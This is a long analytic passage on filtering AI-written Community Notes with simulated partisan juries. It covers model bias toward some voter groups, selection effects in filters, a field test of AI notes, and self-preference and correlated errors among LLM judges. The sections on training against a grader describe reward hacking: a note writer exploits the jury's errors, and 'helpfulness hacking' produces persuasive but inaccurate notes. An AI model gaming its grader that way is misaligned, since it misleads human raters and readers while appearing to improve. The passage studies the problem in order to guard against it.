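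In the European Parliament, by contrast, models predicted the votes of the right better than those of the left. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the five models it tested were usually most accurate for centrist and liberal groups. GPT-4o predicted 88.5% of the votes of Renew, a liberal group, without knowing the member's group and 89.9% when the prompt included it. A centrist group often votes with the majority, so a model could do well on it by guessing that most proposals pass. The models were consistently more accurate for two groups on the right, ID and ECR, than for the Left and the Greens.

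Work on German voters points to a different weakness, confusion between neighboring parties. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's voting advice with that of an expert model. The language model usually chose the right ideological bloc but often the wrong party within it. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to fewer than 2% of respondents and recommended BSW, a newer left-wing party, too rarely. Its advice matched the expert model's especially well for supporters of the far-right AfD. A lack of training text about new parties cannot fully explain the errors, because the error was larger for Die Linke, which is much older than BSW.

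The model was giving advice rather than imitating voters. But if simulated raters failed to distinguish between parties in the same way, simulated supporters of Die Linke would answer like supporters of a larger left-wing party, and the left would appear to agree on notes that actually divide it.

Earlier simulations also had trouble with Germany. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo simulated American voters better than German ones, and that its results varied across the German parties. The American profiles included ideology and party, which made the task easier. A forecast of the 2025 German election in *Matching-LLM* (2024) needed a separate correction for each party, calculated from the two previous elections. Even then, it wrongly put the Greens first in two of the 16 states.

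*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) used four OpenAI models to estimate how likely each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents was to vote, and for whom. The models received ten facts about each person, such as age, income, district and interest in politics, but no political opinions. The totals came close to the 2021 election result, but the models' training data extended to at least October 2023 and could have included that result. Close totals also don't show that the individual predictions were right. Neruda and colleagues expected support for some parties to be harder to predict than for others, because political cynicism predicts support for the populist party ANO better than demographics do.

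Accuracy for the 2024 European Parliament elections also varied substantially by country and language, according to a study by von der Heyde and colleagues summarized in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026). Newer models may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a specialized model that matched Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 at predicting the direction of differences between groups. But direction is the easiest part of a group difference to predict, and the author sells a product based on the specialized model.

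The Brazilian experiment in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis is closer to rating texts. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six small or older language models, trained on some of these choices, predicted the others better than a rule that always picked the policy from a person's own political side. A person's political side therefore doesn't fully predict their policy preferences, even when an election has only two main candidates. The models were more accurate for participants who were liberal, younger or more educated.

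### Supporters of Bangladesh's two main parties

A two-party divide can also be hard to simulate if it has little to do with left and right. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested eight personas from Bangladesh, including supporters of the Awami League and of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). The others represented two genders and four religions. The prompt named the persona and told the model to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

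Seven models and real partisans from each group answered the same 40 questions for each political persona. Three Bangladeshi experts judged each answer good or bad by majority vote. They approved 87% to 90% of the real partisans' answers. The table shows the approval rates for six of the models.

| Model | BNP supporter | Awami League supporter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | 70% | 60% |
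| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 45% |

The seventh model, Jamba 1.5 Large, scored only 25% for one party, which the paper identifies as the BNP in one place and the Awami League in another. No party was consistently harder to simulate, and with 40 questions, a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

One question was who founded Bangladesh and who declared its independence in 1971. The real BNP supporter accused the Awami League of distorting history and said that Ziaur Rahman, an army officer who later founded the BNP, had really declared independence. GPT-5's BNP supporter called the Awami League's hero an important figure, said no one should monopolize the title "father of the nation", and credited millions of Bengalis. Real supporters of either party might reject this answer, but a jury of similarly mild personas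 could conclude that the two sides nearly agree. The models' answers were also more positive in tone overall, at 5.99 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.60 for people.

However, the judges' standard is not entirely clear. They marked the real supporter's answer to the same question as good and GPT-5's Awami League answer as bad, although the two made nearly the same claims. The approval rates therefore partly measure how convincing or complete an answer was. The study also does not compare personas' ratings of texts with those of real partisans.

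### Choosing the groups

A developer can choose the groups for a simulated jury by party, from survey answers or from past ratings. Each option requires different data.

| Groups | Data needed | Where the data run short |
|---|---|---|
| Party labels | A list of parties, and a model that knows their supporters | New or small parties, less common languages, and voters with no party |
| Survey clusters | Political opinions from a large and varied sample | Countries without regular independent surveys, and issues the surveys omit |
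| Groups inferred from ratings | Many people who have each rated many of the same texts | New platforms, and countries with few contributors |

Party labels are the easiest to put in a prompt, and they suit countries where parties line up with the main disagreements. They work badly for a party like ANO, whose supporters have little in common demographically. Adding a persona for every party also makes the lowest group average more sensitive to errors, so a developer may need to merge parties. To do that, the developer has to know which parties' supporters react to notes in the same way.

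Researchers can answer that question with survey clusters if the survey covers the right subjects. They group people who gave similar answers, whatever their party, and put typical answers from each group into a persona prompt. Germany has good data for this. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) built personas from a panel that surveyed voters 21 times. The Czech survey also asked about trust in institutions and the media, though Neruda and colleagues deliberately left its questions on specific political issues out of their prompts. The choice of questions largely determines the clusters. In Argentina, a questionnaire about taxes and public spending could miss the attitude to elites that best matches disagreement over notes.

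Groups inferred from ratings avoid this problem because they come from the behavior the jury is supposed to predict. They are the best choice for a rater-history model on a platform with plenty of ratings. But they have no names, so a developer using persona prompts still has to work out what the groups believe. They also represent contributors rather than voters, and dividing raters along a single inferred line can hide a third group, as in the pensions example.

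Many countries have little data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti started with 23 countries but dropped ten, including Switzerland, Belgium and Nigeria, because fewer than 1,000 accounts with a known political position had received notes. Among the remaining 13, they could link 166,951 notes to such accounts in the United States but only 7,500 in Mexico. Where ratings are this scarce, survey clusters are a better starting point, and asking some respondents to rate a few dozen notes would show whether the clusters disagree about them.

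Some countries may have no reliable data. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns against extending community notes to repressive states and to certain elections, crises and conflicts. Under a repressive government, people may hide their views in surveys and ratings, and the legal parties may not represent the real opposition. A simulated jury that matched all the available data could reproduce what people feel safe saying rather than what they believe.

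## Filtering drafts before people rate them

Suppose an AI program has drafted the earlier note about crime figures. A simulated jury predicts average ratings of 0.9 on the left and 0.6 on the right. With a baseline of 0.3, that gives a note intercept of 0.45, which is above the developer's cut-off of 0.40, so the program submits the note to Community Notes. Human raters on the left give it an average of 0.9, but those on the right give it only 0.3, so its real intercept is 0.30 and X doesn't display it. The developer adds these ratings to the training data, and the retrained predictor predicts lower ratings from the right for similar notes.

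The program also discarded a draft with a predicted intercept of 0.35, which human raters might have scored at 0.45. Because nobody rates discarded drafts, the developer can judge the filter only by the drafts that passed, and this can make the filter look better or worse than it is.

### The top-scoring draft disappoints

The calculations below measure predicted and human scores in standard deviations from the average draft. They assume that both are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. A real predictor may do worse. In the test by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a rank correlation of 0.45.

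If a program writes 100 drafts, as Supernotes does, the highest predicted score will average about 2.5. Human raters will give that draft only 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, on average. Their score is lower because the draft came top partly by being good and partly because the predictor overrated it.

| Drafts to choose from | Winner's predicted score | Winner's average human score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
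| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Suppose that predicted and real intercepts on the Community Notes scale both average 0.20 across all drafts, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The draft with the highest prediction out of 100 would have a predicted intercept of 0.45, but its real intercept would average 0.35, below the 0.40 needed for display. It would reach 0.40 a little over a quarter of the time, compared with about 2% for a randomly chosen draft, so the filter is very useful even though the draft it picks usually falls short of the threshold.

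The developer can correct the forecast by multiplying each draft's predicted distance from the average by 0.6, which lowers the winner's predicted intercept to 0.35. This doesn't change the ranking. The shortfall would probably grow if the developer also trained the writing model to raise the predicted score.

### A useful filter can look weak

Now suppose the developer submits the top tenth of drafts and checks how well predicted and human scores agree among them. The correlation will be about 0.3 instead of 0.6. All the submitted drafts have high predicted scores, so the differences between those scores are small, while the human scores still vary for reasons that the predictor misses. The formula is

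correlation among submitted drafts = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation among all drafts and s is the standard deviation of predicted scores among the submitted ones. For the top tenth, s is 0.41, which gives a correlation of 0.29. A developer who saw this figure might abandon the filter, even though human raters would score the submitted drafts about one standard deviation higher than unfiltered ones.

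The program predicts a score for every draft, including the rejected ones, so the developer can work backwards from 0.29 to 0.6. But that calculation assumes that predictions relate to human ratings in the same way among the rejected drafts, which nobody has rated, as among the accepted ones.

### Good drafts that nobody rates

Suppose that one draft in ten would succeed with human raters, which is close to the actual rate for human-written notes, and that the filter again submits the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.6, the expected results for 1,000 drafts are:

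| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 39 | 61 | 100 |
| Rejected | 61 | 839 | 900 |

The filter raises the success rate from 10% to 39%, but it rejects more good drafts than it submits. Human raters see only the submitted drafts (the first row), so their ratings would be the same whether the filter had rejected five good drafts or 300.

The missing ratings also affect retraining. If the developer counts every rejected draft as a failure, the 61 good ones enter the training data mislabeled and outnumber the 39 labeled correctly. The retrained predictor then learns to reject similar good drafts.

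Leaving rejected drafts out of the training data is safer. If the simulated conservatives are too critical of notes that correct Republican politicians, the few such notes that pass will do better with human raters than predicted. Retraining will then start to correct the error, but only if enough of these notes pass. A filter that would otherwise pass 100 in 1,000 of them will pass about 11 if it underrates them by one standard deviation. If it underrates them by two, it will pass only about one in 2,000, and the next version of the filter will probably have the same fault.

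### X's evaluator and developers' own filters

X checks drafts automatically, but its published descriptions do not mention simulated partisans. When X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025, it kept new ones in a test mode until it approved them. According to Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*, X assesses these writers with "an open-source, automated note evaluator", which checks whether a note is on topic and whether people would see it as harassment or abuse. The evaluator draws on past input from contributors, as a rater-history model does, but neither check requires predicting how the left and the right would rate the note.

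Developers can also ask X to evaluate a draft before they submit it. According to X's *Evaluate Community Notes* reference page, they send the note's text and the post's ID, and receive a number called "claim_opinion_score". The page doesn't define this number or give its scale. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, which used the score in its own AI writer, says it helps filter out opinionated phrasing. The name also suggests that it measures whether a note makes factual claims or expresses opinions. A note can avoid opinion and still divide partisans, for example by citing a source that one side distrusts.

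X's rate limits encourage developers to filter their drafts. X allows 90 evaluation requests every 15 minutes but only 250 submissions a day, so a developer can have many more drafts evaluated than they can submit.

X also supplies data that a developer could use to retrain a simulated jury. For each submitted note, X's *Search Community Notes Written* page lists the number of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" ratings separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive factors, and the reasons those raters selected. A developer can check the jury's predictions for each side, but only for notes that passed the filter.

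Developers also add their own filters. *World's First AI Community Note* describes three checks by Claude Sonnet 4 that nathanpmyoung added after an early AI writer produced too many poor notes. The checks reject a note if the post was sarcastic or rhetorical, if the note says that something did not happen instead of what did, or if the correction is minor. nathanpmyoung added the second check because the AI writer tended to claim that something hadn't happened after seeing only a few search results.

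Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a program that covers only American politics and writes a note only if it finds evidence that directly addresses the post's claim. Drafts must then pass checks on length and links as well as X's evaluation. Mahadevan also publishes the posts that the program recently declined to correct, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

### A field test of 1,614 AI-written notes

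*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* gives the most detailed evidence on how real contributors rate filtered drafts. From November 2025 to January 2026, the researchers' program submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The program filtered posts before writing notes. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether each post needed a note. It filtered out 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. GPT-5-mini then wrote notes for the remaining posts, and these had to pass checks on links, length and X's claim-opinion score. None of these steps simulated a left- or right-leaning rater, although the program searched for sources from across the political spectrum.

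Contributors of every political leaning rated the AI notes more favorably on average. The table shows the average share of each note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes' advantage was about 11 points among left-leaning raters and 13 among neutral raters, but less than 6 among right-leaning raters. The advantage was smaller in a regression that accounted for differences between individual notes and raters, at about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

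In another version of the regression, which used each person's exact rater factor, the estimated advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right but not until about −1.0 on the left. These points are approximate because they depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Still, the AI notes gained much more approval on the left than on the right, and a filter based only on average approval would not have detected the difference.

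The program's choice of sources could be part of the reason. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, while people cited Reuters in 1.6% of theirs. People cited posts on X far more often than the program did. The researchers did not test whether the difference in sources affected right-leaning raters differently.

Despite their better ratings, a smaller share of the AI notes reached "helpful" status (13.1%, compared with 18.0% of human-written notes). Timing is a likely cause, because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it as potentially misleading, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of notes, 66.0% of the human-written notes came first. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human-written note had 51, and the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

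The researchers tried to remove this disadvantage in several ways. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human-written ones 0.18. Success rates were almost the same among notes with at least 30 ratings (27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human-written ones), and similar for notes written within an hour of each other. Even after these adjustments, the AI notes' better ratings did not clearly lead to more of them being displayed.

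The filters seem to let through unnecessary notes. In the reasons they gave, raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative, but more likely to say that a note wasn't needed. In many of these cases, the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

The study also gives rare evidence of wrongful rejections, because people could still write notes on posts the program skipped. A human-written note later reached "helpful" on 7.8% of the posts the program judged not to need a note, and on 12.2% of those it judged to have too little evidence. The program probably missed other posts that deserved a note, since most skipped posts never received a human-written one. However, these figures cover skipped posts rather than rejected drafts, and a successful human-written note doesn't prove that the program could have written one.

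### Ratings per successful note

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all AI writers instead of just one. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. The notes took 304 ratings for each one that reached "helpful", compared with 908 for human-written notes.

This threefold difference has two parts. AI notes succeeded about twice as often (18.0% compared with 8.9%) and received about two-thirds as many ratings each (55 on average, compared with 81). Fewer ratings don't necessarily mean greater efficiency, because late notes also receive fewer ratings. The AI and human-written notes were also on different posts. AI writers could submit notes only on posts they classified as misleading, while 17.6% of human-written notes were on posts their authors classified as not misleading.

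R Street Institute also estimates that about 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings for a verdict would have succeeded with more, but the true number is probably much lower. The estimate relies on the 88.8% success rate among AI notes with a final verdict, and those notes are a selected group, just like drafts that pass a filter. In the field test, 27.9% of AI notes with at least 30 ratings were "helpful", 0.6% were "not helpful", and more than 70% had no verdict. Counting only the notes with a verdict gives a success rate of 98%.

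A better filter could still save a lot of time. Contributors marked AI notes as unnecessary in 277,282 ratings, about 16% of all ratings of AI notes. R Street Institute assumes each rating takes 1.5 minutes, so these would have taken about 6,900 hours.

Errors in a few developers' filters can now affect a large share of the notes people see. AI accounts wrote 13.9% of displayed notes in R Street Institute's data, but that share grew quickly. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If their filters all rejected the same kind of note, human contributors would have to notice the missing notes and write them.

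None of these figures isolates the effect of pre-screening, because AI and human-written notes also differ in their authors, sources, timing and often the posts they address. To measure the filter's effect, a developer would have to submit some drafts unfiltered and compare the results.

### Releasing some rejected drafts at random

The simplest way to estimate how many good drafts the filter rejects is to send a random sample of the rejected drafts to human raters along with the ones that passed. If the developer releases one rejected draft in 20, each good draft in the sample represents about 20 good drafts among all those rejected. The sample also provides training data for the predictor on kinds of notes that would otherwise never have a chance to succeed with raters.

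The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the filter rejected 900 drafts, 61 of them good. It assumes ten 1.5-minute ratings per draft, or 15 minutes of rater time.

| Share of rejected drafts released | Drafts released | Rater time | Good drafts found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 11 hours | 3 | 33 |
| 20% | 180 | 45 hours | 12 | 15 |
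| 100% | 900 | 225 hours | 61 | 0 |

Rating the 100 drafts that passed would take 25 hours. The filter rejects nine times as many drafts as it passes, so releasing only 5% of the rejected drafts would add 45% to the raters' workload. Raters would also spend almost four hours per good draft among the released drafts, compared with about 40 minutes among those that passed.

Rating could take longer, since ten ratings often aren't enough to determine whether a note is good. At 55 ratings per note, the average for AI notes in R Street Institute's data, the 5% sample would take about 62 hours.

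A developer can reduce the daily rating work by releasing fewer rejected drafts to raters and combining the results over time. Releasing 5% of the rejected drafts from 20 batches of 1,000 would reduce the typical error from more than half of the estimate to about 12% of it, but the rating would still take 225 hours in total at ten ratings per draft.

The developer can also release more drafts from just below the cut-off, where good ones are more common. In the example, the 100 rejected drafts with the highest predicted scores include about 21 of the 61 good ones. But a filter that badly underrates notes about one party may put them far below the cut-off, so the developer should still release some drafts from every part of the score range. Because the developer sets each draft's chance of release, they can weight the results to account for these differing chances.

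Raters should not be able to tell which drafts the filter rejected, since that could influence their ratings. But hiding this is risky, because a bad draft can do harm even if X never approves it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed an MSNBC video of crowds in Boston was from 2017. Only certain users could see the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing rejected drafts only if they failed because of a low predicted score, and still blocking any with broken links or claims their sources don't support.

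## When language models both write and grade the consensus

People can find a filter's mistakes by rating some of the drafts it rejected. If one language model writes a text, another scores it and no person rates the result, the mistakes can stay hidden. Such circular grading is tempting because it is fast and cheap, and because high scores from simulated liberals and conservatives look like agreement.

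Suppose the program that drafts the note about crime figures has learned, wrongly, that conservatives accept any note that cites police statistics. The argument against letting a similar model grade the note has four steps:

1. The writer produces the text that best fits its picture of what each side accepts.
2. The grader scores the text by its own picture of what each side accepts.
3. The two pictures contain the same mistake.
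4. The text therefore scores well whether or not real people on that side would approve of it.

The high score shows that two models agree about conservatives, but it is poor evidence of what conservatives think. The argument depends on step 3, the premise that the two models' errors are correlated. If the grader makes different mistakes from the writer, it will catch many of the writer's. If the models' shared view of conservatives happens to be right, the score will be right too, but it still adds no independent evidence.

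The table shows how much the premise matters. A writer produces 1,000 notes that it predicts both sides would accept, but real raters on both sides would accept only 300. All three graders pass 90% of those 300 notes.

| Grader | Good notes passed | Bad notes passed | Share of passed notes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes different mistakes from the writer, passes 20% of bad notes | 270 | 140 | 66% |
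| Shares half of the writer's mistakes, passes 55% | 270 | 385 | 41% |
| Shares all of them, passes 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

A note that passes the last grader is no more likely to be good than an ungraded one. All three graders could still look equally accurate in a test on human-written notes, because the faults in those notes don't come from this writer's mistakes.

### The same model in both roles

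A model that grades its own writing may also favor it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from American doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Their main measure compares the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model doesn't appear biased just for ranking a good answer highly. All eight, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

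Labeling each answer with its author slightly reduced the judges' bias, by about 0.09 places, so the bias does not depend on such labels. Familiar style may explain it better. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges tend to rate predictable text more highly than people do.

Simulated liberals and conservatives could therefore both give a bonus to a note in the model's usual style, and this could lift it past the display threshold. If every draft comes from the same writer, the bonus hardly affects which one wins. The bonus matters when a system applies a fixed cut-off or compares the model's text with human writing, as the Swiss lawmaker agents did with party press releases.

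*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality from 20 models and describes a bias that can run for or against a model's own answers. The study used two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers were equal, so its measure of bias depends partly on model judges. On deliberately difficult pairs, their decisions matched the judgment of three human experts about 80% of the time.

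Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A list of criteria may not be enough, however, since self-preference persisted in the medical study both with and without one. Neither study asked a model to rate as a partisan.

### Different models with similar mistakes

A model may favor answers from other models in its family as well as its own, so using a different model as the grader may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates this family preference from self-preference and cites Pombal and colleagues, who found family preference even when judges scored answers against a rubric.

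Models from different families can also be wrong in the same way, and the measure Ansari and colleagues used cannot detect this. If all eight judges overrated an answer equally, the measured bias would be zero.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A strong grader could therefore share more of a strong writer's errors than a weak grader would, even if the strong grader came from another company.

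Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Two other comparisons used tasks closer to predicting ratings. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, departures from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 it gives for human forecasters.

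By the earlier formula for the effective number of raters, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. The models' true correlations may be lower, because both studies compare each pair of models with a single human rating or outcome, and anything unusual about that rating or outcome counts as an error for both models.

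Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall could be due to weaker models outvoting the best one. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, which should dilute self-preference but won't remove mistakes that the families share.

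None of these tests measured errors about partisans, but the evidence from earlier sections suggests that models share those too. All six OpenAI models in the headline experiment overestimated how much milder wording would win over Republicans, and all 43 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave answers on the Democratic side by default. A developer could measure the overlap for a pair of models by having both predict each side's ratings of the same notes, then checking how often they err in the same direction.

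### A writer trained against its grader

A writer in training doesn't need to share the grader's mistakes at the start, because it can discover them. The reward it receives has two parts:

reward = real note intercept + grader's error

Training favors drafts with a high predicted intercept, whether it reflects real ratings or the simulated jury's errors. Suppose simulated conservatives rate a note 0.3 higher if it opens with sympathy for the post's author, while real conservatives ignore the opening. The predicted intercept of these notes is then 0.15 too high. If training raises the share of drafts that open this way from one in ten to all of them, the average predicted intercept will rise from 0.215 to 0.35, even if the average real intercept stays at 0.20. Scoring a fresh batch with the same jury will show the same false improvement. Selecting the best of many drafts also exploits such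 errors, but only in drafts that the writer already produces.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model scores text as a stand-in for human approval. They used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller ones on its judgments, and optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Early gains can therefore be real, but a developer who watches only the training score won't see when they stop.

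Reward models also score some opinions higher than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to Pew survey questions, then converted the rewards into percentages that can be compared with the answers of real groups.

The seven reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. When groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67, or 0.83 for political parties alone, though the surveys have only a few party categories. The models tended to match people with more extreme political views less well. Replacing one reward model with another could therefore leave the same people poorly represented.

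Elle also tried three ways of describing the target group in the prompt. The descriptions hardly helped, and most models matched a group better without them. So putting "conservative Republican" in front of a note would probably not make an ordinary reward model simulate a conservative. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

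Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which would train models that write notes against simulated raters, with the expected note intercept as the reward. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, often relies on a small group of people who choose between pairs of answers. RLCF would instead draw on the whole range of Community Notes contributors, using a reward model that predicts their ratings much as the Supernotes jury does.

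With a baseline of 0.3, a draft with predicted averages of 0.9 on the left and 0.5 on the right earns a reward of 0.40. A draft with averages of 0.7 and 0.8 earns 0.45, so training favors the second draft.

Li and colleagues call the risk of persuasive but inaccurate notes "helpfulness hacking", and warn that a more capable writer could assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. Better simulated raters would not remove this risk, because a perfect simulation would give high ratings to whatever misleads real raters. In the field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, contributors preferred the sources and language of the AI notes, but when they criticized a note, they called AI and human-written notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). Contributors can evidently prefer a note's style without judging it more accurate, although these tags don't establish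 which notes were wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding new styles and framings, to keep the writer from repeating a bland formula. This could make the grading less accurate, because the jury's predictions are probably least reliable for notes unlike any that people have rated.

Li and colleagues would leave the final rating to people for the sake of public trust. Human ratings can also expose mistakes that the writer and the jury share. Li and colleagues do want AI to help raters, for example by having one model attack a note and another defend it, but they acknowledge that such tools could make the same errors as the writers.

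No published system appears to use the full RLCF design. The closest is the Community Notes team's program, which Miller and colleagues describe. One of its writers is a version of the language model Grok, trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. Another customized Grok, the Helpfulness Rejector, predicts whether a note will succeed and blocks it if the prediction is too low. Miller and colleagues don't specify the training reward, and the rejector predicts a note's overall success instead of each side's ratings.

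The two models come from the same family and learned from the same kind of data, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts for which the program submitted a note in June 2026 ended up with a helpful one, depending on the feed the post came from. Some of the others may have failed for lack of ratings, but passing the program's filters clearly did not guarantee consensus. People's ratings also limit the harm from shared mistakes, because the program checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three.

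X's collaborative notes involve people earlier, while drafts are being revised. Keith Coleman of the Community Notes team described them to Engadget as "continuous learning from community feedback" (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). De and colleagues studied 285 revisions of these notes that incorporated contributors' suggestions. Scores improved most when a suggestion had challenged the draft's main claim. A grader that shared the writer's mistake would be unlikely to challenge that claim.

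The name RLCF can be confusing because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses it for a method that learns from citations and is unrelated to bridging.

### Where people enter the process

Systems that write statements for a group face the same problem, and two of the best known involve people at different stages. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to summarize a population's views in a small set of statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, which builds on an earlier consensus system by Bakker and colleagues and looks for a single statement that a small group can support.

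| | Generative social choice | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Written answers to a survey | Written opinions, then critiques of a draft |
| How the grader predicts approval | GPT-4 reads each person's survey answers | A reward model trained on people's ratings reads each person's opinion |
| Result | Five statements | One statement, revised after the critiques |
| Human check | 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented | Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time |

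With 100 people and five statements, generative social choice assigns 20 people to each statement. It first finds a statement that 20 people should rate highly, sets those people aside, and repeats the search with the rest. The process comes with a mathematical guarantee that no group of 20 or more people could all agree with some other statement more strongly than any of them agrees with their assigned one.

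But the proof assumes that the predicted ratings are correct. If GPT-4 overestimates how much 20 people like a statement, the process still sets them aside as represented, and they end up with no statement that represents them. Only the human check can reveal this error. The result of 93 out of 100 is encouraging, but the survey asked how chatbots should adapt to their users, which is not a typical partisan issue. The five statements also don't have to bridge groups, because each can represent a different one.

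The Habermas Machine relies on people at more stages. Their ratings train the reward model, their critiques shape the revision, and they judge the outcome. Its tests involved 5,734 participants, and the main findings were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the United Kingdom. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56% doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. Participants often changed their minds during the process, so some of the final agreement may come from the deliberation itself. A simulated jury that reads only people's opening opinions would miss that effect.

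The circularity argument applies to both systems because each uses closely related models to write and to grade. The results with real people are good evidence that mistakes shared by the writing and grading models were not severe enough to make the systems useless, but they don't show that either system can predict which statements Republicans and Democrats would both accept.

A grader can help even if it isn't fully independent of the writer. In the first table, the grader that shares half of the writer's mistakes still raises the proportion of good notes from 30% to 41%. The Supernotes jury, which was trained on human ratings, also helped find drafts that people preferred to random drafts by the same writer.

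Such a result holds only for the writer that produced those drafts. After more training, the developer has to test the new drafts on new people, and can use their ratings to retrain the grader or correct its scores statistically. The test can be fairly small. In the sympathetic-openings example, the jury predicted a gain of 0.135. If measured intercepts typically vary by 0.10 from note to note, human ratings of 50 notes from before training and 50 from after would measure the real gain with a typical error of about 0.02. That is easily precise enough to show that the predicted gain was false.

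## Correcting simulated ratings with a sample of human ones

Human ratings of a small random sample of texts can show how far off a simulated jury is on average, and a developer can then remove that error from the simulated results. Suppose a program has written 10,000 notes and a simulated jury has rated them all. The developer picks 200 at random and has people from both sides rate those too. The corrected average for each side is

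corrected average = simulated average over all notes + average of (human − simulated) over the 200 notes

| | Left | Right | Both sides pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated average, all 10,000 notes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Simulated average, the 200 sampled notes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Human average, the same 200 notes | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Correction | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Corrected average | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |

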